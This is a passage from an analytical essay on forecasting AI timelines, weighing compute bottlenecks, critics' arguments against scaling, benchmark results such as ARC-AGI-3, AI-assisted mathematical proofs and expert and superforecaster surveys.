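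Many people in the industry expect much more than a 60 percent increase. They think AI will improve itself, with each generation building a better successor faster than the last, so that progress keeps accelerating. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

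Naam's estimate is evidence against an intelligence explosion, but a forecaster can accept it and still expect AI's help with research to make up for a moderate slowdown in chip supply. Even if the loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself, it still adds to progress while people keep supplying researchers and chips.

Some measured algorithmic progress might disappear when compute stops growing, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines this problem. Models of an intelligence explosion often depend on a number called r:

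r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

With a fixed stock of chips, research that AI has fully automated speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. But many algorithms work better at larger scales. In Davidson's invented example, a new network design saves about 10 percent of the compute in a small training run but 75 percent in one that is 100,000 times larger. If researchers discover the design at a small scale and measure its savings after training runs have grown for years, they will credit the algorithm with gains that would not have appeared without more chips.

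The size of the error depends on how long companies wait before measuring. Davidson supposes that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. The fair test for a world with fixed compute is to train a model with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, which would make the error smaller. He concludes that the error is probably not a significant obstacle to an explosion, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

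A small correction of this kind makes the table's delays slightly longer. The shortage of chips for experiments could matter more, but nobody has published a good measurement of it. It seems somewhat more likely than not that AI research won't fully make up for a fall in compute growth to 2.5-fold. But it would be surprising if it didn't help at all, given how quickly the success rate on OpenAI's tasks rose.

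### From a shortage to a range of dates

A bottleneck argument usually ends with a single date. A forecaster can turn the argument into a probability for each year by estimating when the input will run short and how likely it is that nothing will make up for the shortage. In the example below, the second column is a judgment of how likely it is that, by the year shown, yearly growth in the largest training run will have permanently fallen to 2.5-fold or less. The third column multiplies this probability by 0.6, the assumed chance that better algorithms and AI research won't fully compensate.

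| By the end of | Compute growth has slowed | Progress has slowed as a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 25% | 15% |
| 2028 | 45% | 27% |
| 2030 | 70% | 42% |
| 2035 | 90% | 54% |

The remaining 46 percent covers a slowdown after 2035 or no slowdown from this cause. Anyone who treats the shortage as decisive replaces 0.6 with 1, which raises the probability that progress will have slowed by 2030 from 42 percent to 70 percent. Someone as confident in substitutes as Believer might use 0.2, which lowers it to 14 percent. The same forecast for chips can therefore lead to very different forecasts for AI, so this number deserves more attention than the exact year in which supply falls short.

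"Slowed" here mostly means a doubling time of around five months instead of 3.6. A stall needs its own, much lower probability, because it requires several sources of progress to fail at the same time.

A forecaster also shouldn't add these probabilities to Gott's 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years. That figure already covers every cause, including a shortage of compute, so adding 27 percent for chips would count the same risk twice. The bottleneck argument should instead shift probability in the default forecast towards the years when supply is likely to be tight.

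Several possible shortages make a slowdown more likely than a single one would, but by less than treating them as independent suggests. If text, chips, power, capital and public opposition each had an independent 20 percent chance of slowing progress, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67 percent. These risks aren't independent, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result also halves the chips, electricity and money needed, and a financial crash could cut several inputs at once.

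The next few record training runs will narrow the range of dates. To stay on course for 10²⁹ operations by 2030, the largest run needs to reach about 4 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2027, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the record is still below 2 × 10²⁷ by then and the time horizons METR measures have kept growing at the same pace, the inputs claim will look weak and the case for substitutes will look strong.

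## Arguments that the method lacks something essential

Today's training method might never produce general ability, even with unlimited chips and electricity. Critics who believe this usually start from something current models do badly, such as counting objects in a picture or learning a new job, and conclude that more compute won't help. If they are right, the sufficiency claim is false even if the inputs and returns claims are true.

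The argument has three steps:

1. Present systems fail at some ability.
2. They fail because of the method and not because of its present scale.
3. General ability requires the thing they fail at.

To show that models fail at a task, a critic has to test the best current ones several times, in a good set-up, and compare them with people. Showing that the method is to blame is harder, because a single failure looks the same whatever caused it. The best evidence would be a score that stays flat while compute grows many times over and developers train models directly for the task.

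To show that general ability requires the missing ingredient, a critic must rule out other ways of achieving it. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a sceptical essay about models of GPT-3's generation, notes that many people thought a chess program could beat every human only if it planned with abstract ideas such as controlling the centre. Searching through moves turned out to be enough. The essay uses this example to question confident predictions of progress, but the example gives equal reason to doubt critics who insist that a particular ingredient is necessary.

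All three steps have to hold. Someone who assigns 90 percent to the failure, and 60 percent to each of the other two steps given the ones before, should assign about 32 percent to the conclusion.

### LeCun: text and the physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. These systems learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of their own actions. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report on a speech he gave in October, he thinks that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, but that most real-world information is much less predictable. He points out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself in all conditions. By late November he was saying that training on text alone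 can never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

He also argues that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Rough figures make this plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child's brain has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text.

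Believers can reply that these bytes aren't equally informative, since most of what the eyes send in one second repeats the second before. People blind from birth also grow up with ordinary intelligence. Developers now train models on images as well as text, so LeCun could be right about text alone but wrong about the models companies sell. His best evidence, driving, is barely relevant to the sufficiency claim, which covers only work done at a computer.

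### Chollet: adapting to something new

François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he conceded that a model with enough memorised skills might automate many jobs, but thought it would fail whenever the world changed. His ARC puzzles test whether a system can adapt to new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he still held that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization."

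The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, gives players unfamiliar games without instructions, so they must work out both the rules and the goal. Models scored below 1 percent at its launch in 2026, according to R&D World. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

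Astra also learned quickly, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, admits it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

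This is the best evidence against any of the critics, because the test was Chollet's own and he had said what it measured. It also counts against the common claim that language models can't build world models or plan, because Astra invented a shorthand for the objects and rules in each game and used it to plan sequences of moves. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* criticizes MuZero, an earlier game-playing system, because it could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. ARC-AGI-3 tests for that missing ability by using games that are new to the system playing them.

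The result is weaker evidence about the physical world, which is LeCun's concern, because the games proceed in turns and follow fixed rules. Astra was also expensive, costing nearly $19,000 for a full run in the better set-up, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Sutskever: generalizing and learning on the job

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

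To explain how such a model can also excel at tests, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student. He suspects that when companies choose what to include in reinforcement learning, they take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on.

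Patel suggested that pretraining might do for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person. Sutskever accepted this for seeing and moving, which our ancestors practised for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution has not had time to prepare us for either. He concluded that people have a better way of learning than models do.

Language models learn from far more words than people do. A 15-year-old has heard or read perhaps 200 million words, and Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, trained on about 5,000 times as many. But a company pays for training once and can then run millions of copies of the model, so inefficient learning matters mainly where data is scarce, as with the habits of one office or the history of one project.

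Learning on the job is the part of the objection that matters most for the sufficiency claim, which covers projects of up to a month. Sutskever points out that people lack most of the knowledge an AGI is supposed to have and make up for it by learning continually. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so the model can carry forward only what fits in its working text and notes.

Believers think that notes and a long context may be enough for a model to learn new work without changing its parameters. ARC-AGI-3 supports this view over short periods, since Astra mastered new games at human speed with its parameters fixed. But people in ARC Prize's trials played about nine games in 90 minutes, which is much shorter than a month in an unfamiliar firm. The evidence from longer periods is less favorable to the believers' view. R&D World describes AI agents that had six days and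 budgets of $3,000 to do research. They reviewed the literature and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, had trouble using reviewers' feedback and produced papers that were rejected.

### Marcus and doubts about understanding

Whether a model "really" understands anything matters to a forecaster only if the answer helps predict what the model will do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thought needs parts that can be recombined by rules, like words in a sentence, because anyone who can imagine a blue block on a red one can also imagine the reverse. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* relays the argument that neural networks lack such structures and will therefore reach a limit. The essay mentions that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a maze described in words or reverse a long word, as evidence that the model had memorised cases instead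 of learning to reason.

Current models manipulate strings and follow arbitrary rules almost perfectly, so those particular failures didn't last. Fodor may still have been right that thought needs the structures he described. If so, either networks can learn those structures, or they can write them down as they go, as Astra did with its shorthand.

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called Astra's shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating". He may be right that general ability requires such models. But if Astra learned to build them through ordinary training at larger scale, the method wasn't missing anything needed to produce them. Marcus notes that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI added something new.

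Marcus also makes testable predictions. He expects AI to perform best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about AI's performance on ten tasks. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

### What happened to earlier limits

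These are some tests on which models once did very badly:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder puzzles | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | below 1% (launch, 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| SWE-bench, software faults | 1.7% (GPT-4, 2023) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025; Verified selection) |
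| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | about 8% (best model, January 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, November 2026) |

The recent ARC scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and o3's score comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Anthropic reported the later scores on SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be hard, but its makers never claimed that models couldn't pass it, so its row is weaker evidence about the critics' claims than the other rows.

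Early scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose as pretraining grew. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that it took four years to get from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. In 2024, such slow progress was a good reason to suspect the method. Then in December 2024, o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs wouldn't solve his puzzles soon, but anyone who concluded the same about scaling in the broad sense was wrong within months.

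In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often doesn't learn that B is A. GPT-4 answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of the time when given the parent and asked for the child. Models can easily reverse a sentence that is in their prompt, so the fault lay in how training stores facts. Researchers at Meta reduced the problem in 2024 by also training on reversed text, but that change targeted one specific fault and doesn't suggest that models became better in general at learning from a single statement.

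A model sometimes scores poorly because of how the test is set up. Five days after Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* recorded 100 percent on the public games for a system called Tycho. Tycho gives a model one continuous conversation per game and a helper that builds and tests a simulation of the game's rules. Public games are a weaker test than hidden ones, but the model inside Tycho evidently had abilities that a plain test would have missed.

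### What a run of overcome failures proves

Models have overcome all five failures in the table, at least in large part. By Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an unknown probability from past results, the chance that they overcome the next one is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Anyone who now cites a low score as proof that models can't do something should expect that score to rise.

But this record is a biased sample. Every row is a failure that somebody turned into an automatically graded test, which developers could then train on. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The table leaves out failures that nobody knows how to grade, such as poor judgment after three weeks on a project.

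Targeted training probably explains part of the rise. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Models took seven months to saturate ARC-AGI-3. Chollet had predicted about a year in a February 2026 post, but he added that scores would rise quickly if big laboratories targeted it as they had ARC-AGI-2 (a user quotes the post in a Hacker News discussion alongside intenex).

If targeted training were the whole explanation, progress on one test shouldn't carry over to a related test that the developer had neglected. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, fits this pattern. It scores 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so it looks very much like Sutskever's first student. GPT-6.2 does well on all three, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that comes from better generalization or from training aimed at all three.

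The run of successes therefore had a probability of perhaps 0.9 if the sufficiency claim is true and perhaps 0.6 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the claim. The ratio would be much higher if models had overcome the failures without training aimed at those failures.

### Simple tasks that models still get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for tasks that are easy for people but that models still fail. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with four close variants of one problem. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs without steam rising from them. The team gave every question six times to each of 18 models.

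The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. A model that is also used as an office assistant needs this kind of consistency because its user can't check every answer.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models were consistently weak on visual questions that people find easy, and in *StateSight* (2026) the largest group of errors on spatial puzzles came from misperceiving the picture. Across 19 kinds of problem, models also tended to fail at the ones people got right most often, and people did worst at logic and arithmetic.

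This supports LeCun's view that these systems handle language more easily than the visible world. Extra reasoning barely helps with vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks.

Newer models, on the other hand, do much better, even though reasoning longer doesn't help:

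| Model | Consistency on vision tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1, early September 2026 | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 90.2% |

Neither company could have trained on these questions, since Google published them only in late November and keeps most of them private. A permanent limit of the method shouldn't shrink this much in about ten weeks. The companies may have trained on similar pictures, though.

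Two features of the exam also weaken the sceptics' case. First, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their test panel had failed it, so some failures were guaranteed. Second, even after the team had removed every problem that fewer than three of four people solved, individual people answered 90.8 percent correctly, which is less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody gave the same person four variants four times each, so we can't compare the 85.8 percent with a human score.

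The charge of memorisation fits well with 8 percent of the wrong answers, in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. But only about a tenth of all answers were wrong, so this happened in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The exam and the research agents' trouble with feedback together justify a ratio of perhaps 1.2 against the sufficiency claim, mostly because of the agents.

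### Moved goalposts and corrected tests

When a model passes a test, critics often say that the test didn't measure what matters. Sometimes they are right, and the easiest way to check is to look at what they said before the result. ARC Prize announced when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it can fairly repeat this now. It was less careful in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published while models were still failing, where it wrote that novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation were "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents." It waited until Astra had passed to stress that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, though both statements may be true.

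An honest critic also revises a forecast that turns out wrong, as Chollet did twice. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 meant all intuitions about AI would need updating. A few weeks later, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows some ability to adapt but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". Many readers had thought the test showed more than that, but he was still crediting the models with an ability he had previously denied them.

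Finally, the objection should be about a flaw that would also matter if a person took the test. METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many SWE-bench solutions is a valid correction, because maintainers would also reject such code from a colleague. Someone who dismisses a correct solution because "it's only pattern matching" hasn't identified a flaw in the work.

### What the mathematical proofs imply

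In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Memorisation can't explain these results, because the answers weren't in any training data, though some of the ideas may have been. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this (Live Science, September 2026).

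The proofs are hard to reconcile with LeCun's arguments. In talks from 2023, he argued that a model writing one token at a time will drift off course because errors compound over a long answer. That follows only if the model can't notice and repair its mistakes, and long proofs show that it can. His more recent explanation, that mathematics consists of predictable sequences, doesn't fit well either, because a proof that mathematicians had sought for generations was not predictable. Mathematics is different because a computer can check the result, so success there doesn't show whether the same methods will work in the physical world.

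Chollet's claim is about efficiency, and the Navier–Stokes proof was inefficient. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work. The proof rules out the idea that language models can only interpolate between things they have seen, but ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence that they learn new skills quickly.

The proofs fit Sutskever's view easily, since his first student would be very good at mathematics after so much practice. They still count slightly against him, because he had attributed the gap between test scores and real performance partly to companies rehearsing for the tests, and a company can't rehearse an open problem. If models with this training now began to do comparable work in law or management, where nobody can check answers automatically, that would be strong evidence against his claim about generalization.

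Marcus predicted in September that Astra would do best where answers can be checked, so its excellent results on proofs don't weaken his position. They are still modest evidence for the broader claim that the method is sufficient, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. People on both sides expected mathematics to be among the first fields AI would master, but many who doubted the method would not have expected it to get this far.

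## Expert opinion, investment and evidence counted twice

LeCun, Amodei, Sutskever and Marcus have seen much the same public evidence, yet they disagree about where scaling leads. If a forecaster has already weighed their arguments, the fact that these experts believe them is often not further evidence. Similarly, a reader who has checked every step of a proof learns nothing more about whether the theorem is true from hearing that its author believes it.

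An expert's belief does add evidence if she has private knowledge. Staff at an AI company have used models that outsiders haven't seen, and they may not be free to explain why they are confident. Her belief also counts if she judges public evidence better than the forecaster does, which a record of past predictions can show. In either case, her stated belief is weaker evidence if she has money or a reputation at stake, because she may not say what she thinks.

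### What the surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2047, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

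Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", and the combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116, down from 2164 the year before. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts by saying that full automation requires economic deployment. But according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the question was when occupations become *automatable*, so deployment shouldn't matter. An earlier sample showed a gap too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers, the forecast for full automation was 122 years away, much later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

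The form of the question also affects the answer. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, asked half the participants for the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half for the probability after 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues say this difference in framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and puts the median expert's probability of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts' probabilities range from 1 to 60 percent. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey programme to report either that researchers expect machines to match us at everything by 2047 or that they consider it unlikely by 2048.

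*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The project also questions superforecasters, who have had unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, and members of the public.

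LEAP's eighth wave, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The ninth and tenth waves covered AI's risks and benefits, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

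The median expert's answer was 2050, but this date comes with a condition. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80 percent. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming that it does. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Assuming the panel ever agrees | Overall |
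| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall forecast reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. If the definitions were the same, these figures would suggest a probability well below 20 percent for the sufficiency claim, which has a deadline of 2035. But the claim sets a lower standard, since the system has to match paid professionals on only half of a sample of projects. That could easily double the probability.

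Predicting a vote also differs from predicting a fact. In LEAP's second wave, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would call poor generalization a serious limitation of AI in 2030, and their median answer was 50 percent. A panelist might give that answer because she is certain the panel will split evenly, not because she thinks the limitation has an even chance of persisting. The Forecasting Research Institute once confused the two when it reported a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, though the question was about what panelists would say in 2030. According to the comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the post and its report after readers objected.

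Forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to check. In the eighth wave, experts forecast the 80 percent horizon, then 1.5 hours. Their median prediction for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. This implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run average, although the recent pace was much faster. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

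The median expert didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Even at the old pace, going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes less than nine months, so the experts were predicting a sharp slowdown. That counts against the returns claim, but only slightly, because actual progress had nearly passed their short-term forecast within weeks. If 80 percent horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, November's 50 percent horizon of 27 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, already close to the level they expected in 2030. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 against the returns claim seems enough, which lowers the claim's probability from 80 to 78 percent.

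### A forecast that came true early

In its second wave, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" (*Wave 2*, 2025). Events have since answered the question. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. The median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 chance at about 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or less.

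AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes hardly affects the forecast, since substantial assistance from AI is enough. Earlier work by people also helped. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed these equations could produce a singularity, and that work from 2013 onwards began to change this.

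The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, an expert who said 81 percent gets (1 − 0.81)², or 0.04, and one who said 30 percent gets 0.49. The first expert gave the event 2.7 times the probability that the second did, so someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now give the first a 73 percent chance of being the better forecaster on questions like this.

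One such result is weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated person who says 30 percent will see the event happen three times in ten. Even if events like this really happen 81 percent of the time, it would take five or six independent questions, on average, to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. LEAP's other questions about mathematics and programming aren't independent of this one, because the same improvement in models affects them all.

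The forecasts for 2027 are harder to score. Many experts with low forecasts pointed out that a prize requires at least two years of scrutiny after publication, and the only time the prize was awarded, it took more than seven. If the question requires official acceptance, a proof from September 2026 comes too late for 2027, and someone who said 3 percent may have expected the proof and correctly predicted that it wouldn't be accepted in time. The delay shouldn't matter for the 2040 forecasts.

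The experts' reasons are more informative than their scores. Some gave low forecasts because of the base rate of one solution in 25 years, which was a sensible starting point and still is for problems that AI can't yet tackle. Others did so because they believed language models could never produce the necessary ideas without an entirely new architecture, and the proofs are strong evidence against that.

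Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Hassabis knew less than the president about the problems but more about unreleased AI, and he had a commercial reason to sound confident. His statement still deserved some weight because it set a time limit, so people would notice if he was wrong. A rival company produced a solution 20 months after he spoke.

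Larger surveys produced worse forecasts. According to VentureBeat, participants in Grace and colleagues' survey thought in 2023 that AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing problem of this kind. In December 2024, more than 1,000 surveyed researchers put the date at about 2054. Todd (2026) reports this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, along with his own failed forecast, which gave it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027.

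### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested skill more systematically, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about humanity's survival, especially about long-run threats from AI. The two groups exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither materially changed the other's mind.

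The specialists and the superforecasters probably weighed the same facts differently. If the specialists had been more pessimistic because they knew facts that the superforecasters didn't, four months should have been enough to share them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with one group that was worried about AI and another that was sceptical. The project found reasons for only about 1 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the two groups' forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Their forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent.

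By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that the groups had given to what happened in AI. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
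| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't necessarily mean that specialists understand their own field better, because they did worse than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists expected more technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

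Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat a simple program that extended each current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a program. The result is still evidence against letting expert hunches override a measured trend without a specific reason.

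Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk, so the tournament can't show which side is right about the distant future. A sharper test will come in 2030, when forecasters can check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists gave it 9 percent.

### What people gain by their opinions

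Staff at AI companies usually own shares in them, and their employers need investors, customers and recruits. An optimistic statement from them is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the head of a company would publicly predict rapid progress with a probability of 0.95 if it were coming and 0.8 if it weren't. The prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, in favour of rapid progress. If the same person admitted that progress had stalled, the ratio would be 0.2/0.05, or 4, in favour of a stall.

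Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, argue that insiders' views shift with commercial need. This fits what happened in late 2024, when companies began to promote reasoning models after larger pretraining runs disappointed their developers. But o1 had just shown that the new method worked, so an honest person would have changed her message then too. We can't tell from the timing whether the new message was a sales pitch or a justified change of mind, so it makes sense to discount the insiders' confidence and check the results they point to.

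Insiders sometimes say things that could cost their employers money. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow such work. This request is harder to explain as salesmanship than a prediction of large profits would be, although warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The statement is fairly good evidence that many insiders sincerely expect fast progress. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues who work together and see the same internal data can easily make the same mistake.

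Known critics have the opposite incentive. Their readers, invitations and reputations depend on a position they have defended for years, so another sceptical essay from Marcus has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does another optimistic interview from Altman. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. An admission from a critic is much stronger evidence. When Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier after GPT-6 Astra's result, he gave up part of his earlier position and gained little by doing so.

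Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months and concluded that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. They had forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

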